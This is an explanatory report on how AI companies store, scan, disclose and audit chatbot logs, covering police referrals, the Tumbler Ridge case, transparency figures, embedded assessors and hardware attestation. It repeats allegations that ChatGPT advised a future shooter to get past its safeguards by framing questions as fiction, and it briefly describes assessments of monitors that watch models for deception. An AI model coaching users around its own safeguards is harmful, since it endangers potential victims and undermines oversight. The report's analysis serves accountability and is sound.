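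Pfefferkorn worries about those broader warrants, which police have already served on Google for search terms and locations. They became so common that Google stopped storing Android users' location history. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at protesters, people seeking abortions or immigrants without legal status, and whether it could redesign its systems so that it could not comply. Pfefferkorn (2026) adds that a chatbot becomes more useful as it remembers more, but this also makes the company's log a fuller record of the user's life.

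OpenAI (2025) set out its rules for government requests in a policy that took effect on January 1, 2026. These are the rules for American authorities:

| Request | What OpenAI requires | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| Account information without content | A subpoena, court order or warrant | Discloses the data specified |
| Prompts, replies and files | A valid warrant or equivalent | Discloses the data specified |
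| Preservation | A valid request | Keeps the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if asked |
| Emergency disclosure | A good-faith belief that the data is needed to prevent death or serious injury | Decides case by case |

OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional. It says only that it "may" tell them when it preserves their data. A session due for deletion after 30 days could therefore remain on OpenAI's servers for months longer while the customer believed it was gone.

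### When the company calls the police

A company can also report a user on its own initiative. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. His messages turned into threats to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers found that he had also been harassing the woman directly, and they arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years of probation under a deal that spared him prison and a felony conviction.

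The officer who read the file said it contained the man's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies reveals less, but a reader then can't tell whether the chatbot discouraged the man, went along with his messages as if they were fiction or made matters worse.

Anthropic has also reported users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts this as one of two voluntary reports in six weeks. The other concerned a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. When a user threatens a company's staff, the company is both the monitor and the potential victim, though any company would report a credible threat of that kind.

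### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada in February 2026 is an argument against doing too little. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered calling the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical article by the law firm Edelson, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to contact Canadian police and that the company's leaders decided against it.

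At the time, OpenAI required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before it would make a report. SeekYourSounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned* reports that the company justified its caution by saying that an unexpected police visit can be distressing. According to the same article, British Columbia's government complained that OpenAI's representatives had not mentioned the account at a previously planned meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting. The representatives asked for a police contact the following day.

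The company's failure went beyond one judgement about one account. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, write that OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's conversations several times in June 2025. The ban didn't keep the attacker out, because OpenAI missed a second account. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) repeats allegations, first made by the magazine Mother Jones, that ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting questions as fiction. If these allegations are true, the company had a problem with what ChatGPT said as well as with whom the company alerted.

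Nobody can know whether a report to police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later. But the company's monitoring found the account, and people reviewed it. Critics can fairly ask what the monitoring was for if it led only to a ban that the attacker got around.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) says it has since hired lawyers in California to look into legal action against OpenAI. The province's attorney general also wants Canada to change its Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable.

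### Where the thresholds stand

OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk to others, though its reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in the conversation. O'Leary also promised Canada's government a direct contact for its police and regular checks on the thresholds that trigger automated flags. In difficult cases, mental health and behavioural experts help OpenAI's reviewers assess the risk. OpenAI says it investigates the most serious cases more deeply using structured criteria, but it hasn't published those criteria in enough detail for an outsider to apply them.

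Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting to the police, according to Brinsa, so Claude users know even less than ChatGPT users about what would lead to a report.

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) observes that it also gave no earlier figure for comparison. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much the looser rule has changed the number of referrals. OpenAI is due to begin regular reports in early 2027.

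It is easy to underestimate how many harmless people a looser threshold would refer to the police. In an invented example, 1,000 flagged accounts describe shootings, and two of their owners will carry one out. A strict rule might refer 20 people, including one of the attackers, while a loose rule might refer 300, including both. The loose rule catches one more attacker but also sends the police to 279 more people who would have hurt no one. Many people would accept that to prevent a massacre, but a company that hears mostly about the attacks it missed will be under pressure to keep lowering the threshold.

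### Canada's bill and the objection to it

The Canadian government introduced the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) on June 10, 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate large chatbots for the first time. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious bodily harm. This threshold sounds considerably lower than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk.

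The bill wouldn't directly require companies to report such users, but they would have to publish their criteria for notifying the police, if they had any, and disclose how many notifications they made and to which agencies. The Commission would also learn the circumstances of the notifications, but the published version would leave those out to protect investigations. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* suggests that the public could then judge what companies ought to be required to report. This would improve verification because users could find out when a company changed its threshold for notifying the police.

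No law has followed yet. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still before a House of Commons committee on December 5, 2026, and that the committee would consider amendments in 2027.

Civil-liberties critics object to what the bill would encourage companies to do. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy … at risk* argues that chatbot companies would become intermediaries between users and the police. Facing unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of their global revenue, they would have every reason to be cautious in ways that harm their users. The bill states that it doesn't require companies to search for harmful content. But it would also make a chatbot interrupt the conversation and offer crisis services as soon as a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and software can't do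 this without examining what every user writes. A chatbot could meet that duty without keeping a log, because it could check messages during the conversation and then delete them.

A deeper objection to any scanning that feeds police reports is that it searches everyone's messages before there is any suspicion and without a judge's approval. Officers who want to read someone's messages normally have to persuade a judge that they have grounds to suspect that person. The usual reply is that the company is a private business with its own rules. That is fairly convincing when a reviewer finds an explicit death threat and calls the police, but it becomes less convincing the more the state sets the criteria and punishes companies that fail to meet them.

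### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

US federal law requires online services that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to law enforcement. The law doesn't require services to search for the material. If it did, courts might treat the services as government agents, whose searches can require a warrant.

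Canada also has a mandatory reporting law for internet services. *Bill C-216* would clarify which services the law covers and require all notifications to go to one designated police body. The *Safe Social Media Act* would keep the reporting duty and allow regulations that require companies to block uploads of the material that must be reported, an exception to its general rule against compulsory searches.

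AI companies already search voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting it and support for investigators. The reporting duty probably helps explain why OpenAI keeps suspected images for manual review even when a customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. So even under its strictest storage promise, OpenAI keeps some content that a court or the police could later obtain.

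### Proofs do not bind courts

Suppose a provider could prove that its servers ran only a malware scanner and deleted every session after 30 days. If it then received an order like Judge Wang's, it would have to change the deletion code. The proof would have been accurate until that day. A customer whose software checked the proof before sending each prompt might notice the change and stop sending prompts, but couldn't retrieve the sessions already on the server. If the order also barred the provider from disclosing it, the provider might not be able to explain the change.

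A court can obtain any logs except those the provider never kept and those it can't decrypt. The first exception protected the ZDR customers in the Times case, and it protects Android users whose location history Google no longer stores. But not keeping logs protects only past data. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted, and a future judge might order a provider to start keeping prompts that it now processes without recording.

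Encryption protects logs from a court order to the provider only if the provider lacks the key. In November 2025, during the dispute over the 20 million chats, OpenAI said that it was working on encrypting ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that even the company couldn't read them. Automated systems would still look for safety problems and could pass serious cases to a small team of reviewers. A court could order OpenAI to produce whatever reached those reviewers, because it would be readable. When customers hold the keys or the logs, a court can still order them to produce the logs, but they then know about the order and can contest it.

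Deleting logs also destroys evidence of what the provider did with them, which makes its conduct harder to verify. The publishers accuse OpenAI of causing this kind of loss, though their dispute is about copyright. A provider can reduce the problem by deleting the content quickly but keeping a separate record of which employee opened which session, when, and for what stated reason. A court could demand that record too, but it would reveal much more about the company's staff than about what its customers wrote.

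## Transparency reports and independent audits

Outsiders can learn something about a company's servers without a lawsuit. Many companies publish transparency reports, which are periodic counts of government requests, banned accounts and similar events. Some also let auditors examine their controls. Such reports and audits could help show whether companies use monitoring only for safety, but so far they have mostly covered other things.

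### Counting secret requests

In April 2010, Google published a map of how often each government had asked for its users' data. The map covered about 12,500 requests from the second half of 2009. Twitter followed in 2012 and Microsoft in March 2013. That June, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's access to data from large internet companies. Many customers concluded that the companies handed over everything, and the companies wanted to publish numbers to show that they didn't. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple issued their first reports that year, and Verizon and AT&T followed early in 2014.

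Secrecy rules have kept exact counts of national security demands out of companies' transparency reports. The FBI can demand a customer's identity through a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, and it can usually forbid the company to mention the letter. In 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let companies report such demands in bands, and Congress wrote a version of this into law the next year. The narrowest band is 100 wide, combines every kind of national security demand and comes with a one-year delay. For 2024, Anthropic reported 0–99 letters, orders and directives, targeting 0–99 accounts, so it could have received anything from none to nearly two a week. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact figures and lost in an appeals court in 2023.

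Some companies tried to get around gag orders with a warrant canary, a regularly repeated statement that the company has received no secret order. If an order arrives, the company drops the statement, and readers can infer why. The theory is that a government can compel silence more easily than it can compel a lie, though US courts haven't settled the point. Reddit left its canary out of the report it published in March 2016, and its chief executive declined to explain. Apple wrote in 2013 that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. It later dropped the sentence, but that may have been because the rules on what companies could report had changed.

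A warrant canary warns of outside compulsion, so it would stay in place if a company decided by itself to let its strategy team read customers' sessions. A dated, specific statement would be more useful, such as "no team outside safety received session data between January and June". Readers couldn't check it directly, but if it were false, the company would risk a deception case like the one the FTC brought against Avast.

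### Whether publication changed anyone's conduct

There is little evidence about the effects of transparency reports. Christopher Parsons, a Canadian political scientist, studied telecommunications companies' voluntary reports in 2019 and judged that they had a limited effect on companies and governments, partly because they were not standardised.

Companies' own counts seem to have been more useful in two other cases, where they gave people evidence for their arguments, though the counts alone didn't cause the changes that followed. When Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016 over secrecy orders, it cited its count of nearly 2,600 in 18 months, more than two-thirds of them with no end date. The next year the department told prosecutors to limit most such orders to a year, and Microsoft dropped the case. In 2021 Google published its count of US warrants for data on everyone near a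 given place, which had risen from 982 in 2018 to 11,554 in 2020. Critics of these warrants quoted the figures widely before Google stopped storing the location history.

In both cases the company had a commercial reason to publish figures that embarrassed the government. A count of how often a company's own product team had asked for safety logs would embarrass the company itself, so the older reports are a poor guide to whether voluntary reporting would expose secondary use.

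### The AI companies' figures for early 2026

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) are the two companies' main transparency pages. Both cover January to June 2026.

| January to June 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests without content | 620 | None published by July 23, 2026 |
| Government requests for content | 146 | None published by July 23, 2026 |
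| Emergency requests | 28 | None published by July 23, 2026 |
| Banned accounts | Not given | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | Not given | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | Not given | 42,000 |
| Child-safety reports | 126,597 | 15,079 |
| Sessions that staff opened | Not given | Not given |
| Internal requests to use the data for other purposes | Not given | Not given |

Government requests for ChatGPT content are growing quickly from a small base. OpenAI received 13 content requests in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It disclosed data in only one out of ten emergency cases. In early 2026, it received 146 content requests, nearly double the previous half-year's figure.

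These counts leave out much of what reaches outsiders. OpenAI handles civil subpoenas through a separate process, so the table omits the order to give newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI, 2026). The table also omits the company's own reports to the police. It made 200-odd of these from July to September 2026, more than all the content requests it received in the six months before.

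Google and Microsoft have traditionally counted government requests across the whole company. By 2023 Google was receiving about 200,000 every six months, but readers couldn't tell how many were for Gemini conversations rather than emails. Microsoft's figures have the same problem with its Copilot assistant. Microsoft does count requests about business customers separately and reports how many it rejected or redirected to the customer, which is a useful model for companies that sell agents to businesses. Its annual report on responsible AI mostly describes its internal processes.

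Anthropic's ban count has risen more than sixteenfold in a year, from the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half of 2025. Part of the rise may reflect a change in what the company counts. Its 2025 page described bans for violating the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The 2026 page adds violations of the consumer and commercial terms of service and the policy on supported regions. The total can therefore include both malware authors and people whose only violation was logging in from an unsupported country. It is debatable whether bans based only on location are safety work, and Anthropic's single total doesn't show how many there were.

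The appeals figures roughly indicate how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. It overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, or about 10.6%. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1,500 out of 36,000, or about 4%. If only the users who won an appeal were innocent, about 0.4% of the bans in early 2026 were mistaken. If users who never appealed were innocent as often as those who did, the share would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true share seems likelier to be near the lower end, since people who open accounts in bulk to abuse them have little reason to appeal. Neither estimate measures the scanners' false-positive rate, because the counts leave out sessions that a classifier flagged, an employee read and the company then cleared.

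The child-safety figures count reports, not people. OpenAI explains that it may submit several reports about one user or one image, and that supplemental reports add to the total. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 were matches with known images, 2,018 were detections by a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 were of other kinds, such as grooming. Anthropic gives no category for the remaining 254.

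Even so, this breakdown shows how reports can reveal a change in monitoring. In an earlier edition, Anthropic said that it found such images through hash-matching, which recognises files that someone has already identified. In a later edition, it added "detection classifiers", which classify images nobody has seen before. Anyone who compares the editions can see that the scanning has widened, and the 2,018 reports show roughly how much the new method contributes. Few people would object to this expansion, but the same kind of disclosure would also reveal a more controversial one.

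The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring companies to describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) both respond to the Act. But Anthropic's report covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so it is little help to a business that runs coding agents through the API.

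### Threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports about particular abusers they caught. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) summarises one case from February 2026. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from these a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reports that in June OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that it linked to China and accused of stirring up American opposition to data centres and tariffs.

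These cases are good evidence that the monitoring finds real abuse, but they also show how much the company's investigators can read. To describe the February user's status reports, someone at OpenAI had to read what amounted to a government employee's working papers, and an investigator could read a dissident's drafts in the same way.

The company chooses which cases to publish. If it opened 1,000 investigations in a year and wrote about the ten best, readers would learn nothing about the other 990, including any that concerned a competitor or a journalist. Failures are also less likely to appear. For example, OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account became public through the press.

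### What a security auditor tests

Companies that sell software to businesses commonly offer two kinds of outside assurance, SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm tests a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security and can also cover confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For an ISO certificate, an auditor confirms that a company runs a management system that meets an international standard. Anthropic holds one for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation governs its AI (Anthropic, 2025).

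Suppose a company's control reads "only approved staff may open a flagged session, and each access needs a recorded reason". A SOC 2 auditor gets the list of approved staff, checks that the system blocks everyone else, and checks that each access in a sample has a recorded reason. These checks would probably catch a company that let every engineer browse customers' sessions.

It would probably miss targeted misuse. In the earlier example, someone added 50 journalists' sessions to a queue of 10,089 flagged ones. If the auditor drew 25 of the resulting 10,139 sessions at random, the chance of drawing at least one journalist's would be

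$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{50}{10{,}139}\right)^{25} \approx 12\%.$$

To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to draw about 600. Even then, the journalist's session would pass, because it would have a flag, an approved reader and a recorded reason. The strategy team's accesses would also pass if the team were on the approved list. An auditor of this kind checks whether staff followed a rule that the company itself wrote. The auditor doesn't ordinarily judge whether an entry on the target list belongs there, or read the source code as visitors to Kaspersky's review centres could.

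The audited company also chooses which systems the auditor examines, pays the fee, and usually shows the full SOC 2 report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Management-system certificates are broader but less specific. Anthropic's ISO certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a process for identifying and handling AI risks, but the company could hold the same certificate after almost any decision about what to scan for.

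### How a tamper-evident log works

An auditor who relies on access records needs to know that nobody has edited them. A hash chain makes edits visible. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes every fingerprint after it.

A toy version shows how. Write each entry as a three-digit number $x_i$, with the first digit for the reviewer and the other two for the session. Start with $h_0 = 1$ and calculate

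$$h_i = (31 \times h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where "mod 1000" means keeping only the last three digits.

| Entry | $x_i$ | Calculation | Fingerprint $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 opens session 17 | 217 | 31 × 1 + 217 = 248 | 248 |
| Reviewer 5 opens session 08 | 508 | 31 × 248 + 508 = 8,196 | 196 |
| Reviewer 2 opens session 31 | 231 | 31 × 196 + 231 = 6,307 | 307 |

The company gives the last fingerprint, 307, to an outside auditor. Later, reviewer 5 regrets opening session 08 and deletes the entry. The last fingerprint is now 919, the last three digits of 31 × 248 + 231 = 7,919, and the auditor notices that it doesn't match 307.

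This formula is so simple that reviewer 5 could restore the fingerprint to 307 by adding a false entry, 818, since 31 × 919 + 818 = 29,307. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute that gives the same fingerprint.

The method works only if someone outside the company holds the fingerprint. If the company keeps the only copy, it can delete the entry, recalculate everything and present 919 as the original. A chain also protects only the entries written into it. If an engineer copies a session directly from the database and no program records the access, every fingerprint will still be correct.

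Anthropic says that each human review of retained data from its most capable models goes into a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify". This promise about reviewers is easy to keep, because the review tool can write to a separate system that reviewers have no permission to change. It is also fairly easy to test, because an auditor can ask a reviewer to open a session and then try to remove the log entry. But the promise doesn't cover the engineers who run the log or the executives who direct them. Protecting the log from them would require someone outside the company to hold the log's fingerprints, and Anthropic's description doesn't mention such an arrangement.

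The log covers only review by people. The overnight scorer in the earlier example runs without a reviewer opening anything, so a complete and accurate log could still omit it. To detect such a scorer, the company would also have to record what programs read.

Eligible business customers can add access transparency logs, which presumably show when Anthropic's staff open their data, and can manage their own encryption keys. Using both could be stronger than using either alone. If Anthropic had to call the customer's key service each time it decrypted a session, the customer could check the access logs against the key service's records, which Anthropic didn't write.

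### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside the company they assess and see systems that ordinary auditors don't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Goodfire analyses models' internal workings, METR tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, investigates how models behave.

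The assessors' access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, which seems close to what an investigation of secondary use would need. But OpenAI's text, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), limits the first assessments to models "during training and internal use". METR, for instance, will receive records from the monitors that watch for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and has preliminarily agreed to a separate assessment of monitors. This work examines whether OpenAI's monitors catch a misbehaving model, and nobody has been asked to find out what OpenAI does with customers' logs.

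The terms still matter, because a later assessment of customer monitoring would probably start from them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out in unusual detail. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

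Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people for four months. Under the publication rules quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

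That last rule would be a serious obstacle in a case like Avast's, where a database shows that a table exists but it may take an employee to explain who asked for it and why. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a related criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

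The assessors differ in independence too. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI and elsewhere, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit falls well short of that. This shortfall matters more for detecting secondary use than for testing a model, since a company that knew when the assessors were leaving could postpone a questionable job until then. Showing the company the findings in advance can also be a problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles include time to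 fix problems before publication. This delay protects customers when the finding is a security flaw, but if the finding were an improper use of customers' data, it would mainly protect the company, unless the assessor could also publish what it originally found.

### The auditors due by December 31

Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The promise came from an accord they signed at the White House on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

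*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent) are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. These steps are all voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

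None of these commitments mentions user data. An auditor hired to examine "model safety" might look at customer monitoring, since the companies count it among their safeguards, but would probably ask whether it catches enough abuse. If auditors pushed companies to detect more without asking where the logs went, the companies might even collect more data. A company could add data use to its auditor's contract, which would be an inexpensive way to make its promises more credible.

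Another gap is the standing of the auditors themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if such assurance were required, but the question is fair. The government's role is also awkward for anyone worried about surveillance. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies, and the director's agencies are among the possible secondary users of the logs.

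### Figures that would reveal a wider scope

A company could publish much more without helping abusers. It would need to divide its counts by purpose and keep the categories fixed from one report to the next. If it changed a definition, it would give the old and new counts side by side for one period, which would have made Anthropic's ban figures much easier to interpret. These invented figures cover two consecutive half-years:

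| Figure | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions scanned | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Sessions flagged, all categories | 1,000,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Flagged for resale or model copying | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| Flagged for all other reasons | 980,000 | 910,000 |
| Sessions that staff opened | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Violations confirmed among those | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Requests from other teams to use the data | 9, of which 1 granted | 10, of which 8 granted |

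Commercial flags have risen more than fivefold, and other teams now get the data almost whenever they ask. A reader could miss these changes by looking only at the totals, because total flags have risen by only 2% and staff open about as many sessions as before. The share of opened sessions that turn out to be violations has fallen from 10% to about 7%, so staff are reading more innocent people's work for each abuser they find. There might be a good explanation, such as a wave of resellers, but the company would have to give it.

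The number of entries added to and removed from the target list in each category would give an earlier warning, because the list changes before the flags do. The number of sessions kept past the normal deletion date and the number of employees allowed to open them would also give an earlier warning.

A company willing to misuse its logs might also misreport how it used them. An outside auditor could recount the figures from the access records if those records covered programs as well as people and someone outside the company held the fingerprints. Small, targeted misuse would be harder to find, since the 50 journalists' sessions would not noticeably change any row. It would help the journalists more if the company sent each customer a list of their sessions that had been opened, delayed where an investigation required it.

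## Hardware attestation of the code that reads user data

Before sending a session, a customer's own software can use remote attestation to check which program will read it, and withhold the session if that program is not the expected one. Transparency reports and audits, by contrast, describe what a company did with data it already had.

The check relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its memory. The processor encrypts whatever it stores in the memory chips, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The processor also holds a signing key, certified by its manufacturer, that it uses to sign a statement of which code the TEE is running.

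### From source code to a released key

Suppose a provider wants to show developers that the program reading their coding sessions is a particular malware classifier. Its engineers compile the classifier's source code into an image, a file containing everything the TEE will run. They calculate the image's hash, called its measurement, and publish it in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

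The provider then loads the image into a TEE. The hardware recalculates the measurement from the loaded code, so the provider can't simply declare it. Once running, the classifier creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a matching private key, which never leaves the TEE. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and a second hash, which ties the report to the public key.

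Without that tie, *OpenPcc* (2026) explains, an eavesdropper could forward a genuine report with a different public key attached. The developer's laptop would verify the signature and then encrypt the session for the eavesdropper. In OpenPcc, the second hash also covers a random number generated for that report, and the report expires within minutes, so nobody can keep using an old one.

Write $m$ for the measurement, $L$ for the set of measurements in the log, $n$ for the random number, $K$ for the public key and $d$ for the second hash. The laptop releases the session only if the signature traces back to the chip's maker and

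$$m \in L \quad \text{and} \quad d = H(n \,\|\, K),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean joining two values end to end. The laptop then encrypts the session with a fresh key, encrypts that key with $K$, and sends both. Only the classifier in the TEE can recover the session. It scans the text, sends the safety team a category and a severity, and wipes its memory.

Every step depends on somebody's honesty or competence:

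| Step | Whom the developer must trust | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Whoever runs the build computer; makers of the compiler and libraries | Add code that isn't in the published source |
| Measurement | The chip maker, or the cloud company in some designs | Report the wrong hash |
| Launch in the TEE | The chip maker; anyone who can touch the machine | Leave or find a way to read the memory |
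| Signed report | Whoever holds the signing keys | Sign a false report |
| Check against the log | The log's operator and the people who watch it | Show different users different logs |
| Release of the key | The maker of the software on the laptop | Skip the checks |
| Processing | The classifier's authors | Leak data through a bug or a permitted output |

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic, raises a concern about the build step. If one party builds the image alone, the others can't be sure that party hasn't added a way to get the data out.

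If Claude Code performed these checks before releasing the key, customers would be relying on Anthropic's own program to check Anthropic's server. But that program runs on the customer's machine, where people can reverse-engineer it, as they did to find the hidden apostrophe. With attestation, customers would therefore rely partly on a program that outsiders can inspect, instead of entirely on a server that they can't.

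### When the provider changes the classifier

The toy formula used earlier for the tamper-evident log (multiply by 31, add the next number, keep the last three digits) can illustrate what would appear on the laptop. In this example, 412 stands for the program in the image, 207 for the target list and 135 for the output format.

| Part of the image | Original classifier | After a change to the target list |
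|---|---|---|
| Program | 31 × 1 + 412 = 443 | 31 × 1 + 412 = 443 |
| Target list | 31 × 443 + 207 = 13,940, so 940 | 31 × 443 + 208 = 13,941, so 941 |
| Output format | 31 × 940 + 135 = 29,275, so **275** | 31 × 941 + 135 = 29,306, so **306** |

The provider logs the measurement 275, and laptops release sessions only to images whose measurement is in the log. Later, someone at the provider adds a competitor's product name to the target list, which changes 207 to 208 and the measurement from 275 to 306.

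If the provider runs the altered image without logging it, the hardware signs a report containing 306. The laptop doesn't find 306 in the log, so it sends nothing and the developer gets an error message instead of an answer. Doing this to all customers would break the provider's own service, and even if the provider targeted only 50 journalists, each would get an error message they could show to a security researcher.

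The provider could instead log 306 as version 2. Laptops that accept any logged version would then send it their sessions, but the log would permanently and publicly show that the classifier changed on that date. If the provider had also published the image, a researcher could compare the two versions and find the new entry. With only the hash, the researcher would know that something had changed, but not whether it was one competitor's name or a thousand malware patterns.

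A cautious customer could accept only versions that an outside auditor had also signed, but the auditor might need days, and new malware would go undetected in the meantime. As a compromise, the provider could update the patterns within a category freely but would need the auditor's signature to add a new category. The program that enforced this rule would have to be part of the measured image, and somebody would still need to check that the new patterns belonged in their category.

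All this assumes that the image contains the target list. If the classifier downloads the list after launch, the hardware measures only the program that fetches the list and searches for what is on it, so the measurement stays at 275 even when the list changes. Remote settings cause the same problem for people who inspect coding agents. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, audited an AI system at Meta, and the audit covered transparency proofs for the language models' prompts as well as for the TEE images. A monitor built from a language model also needs such proofs for its prompt, because the prompt is in effect its target list.

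A dishonest provider could also keep two logs. If it sent a journalist's laptop a log containing 306 and sent everyone else one without it, the laptop would accept the altered classifier and no researcher would notice. To prevent this, users can compare their copies of the log, or an outsider can keep the log. Meta's system checks measurements against a log at the internet company Cloudflare, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

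### What five systems let outsiders inspect

Apple, Google and Meta run TEE-based services for consumer features, such as phone assistants and message summaries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published a design, and OpenPcc is a research prototype from June 2026.

| System | Outsiders can inspect | Closed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Every production image; a public log; source code for some components | The rest of the source and the build process |
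| Google Private AI Compute | Hashes of the server programs; an open-source library for encrypted connections; a summary of an outside audit | The server programs; the attestation evidence, as of November 2025 |
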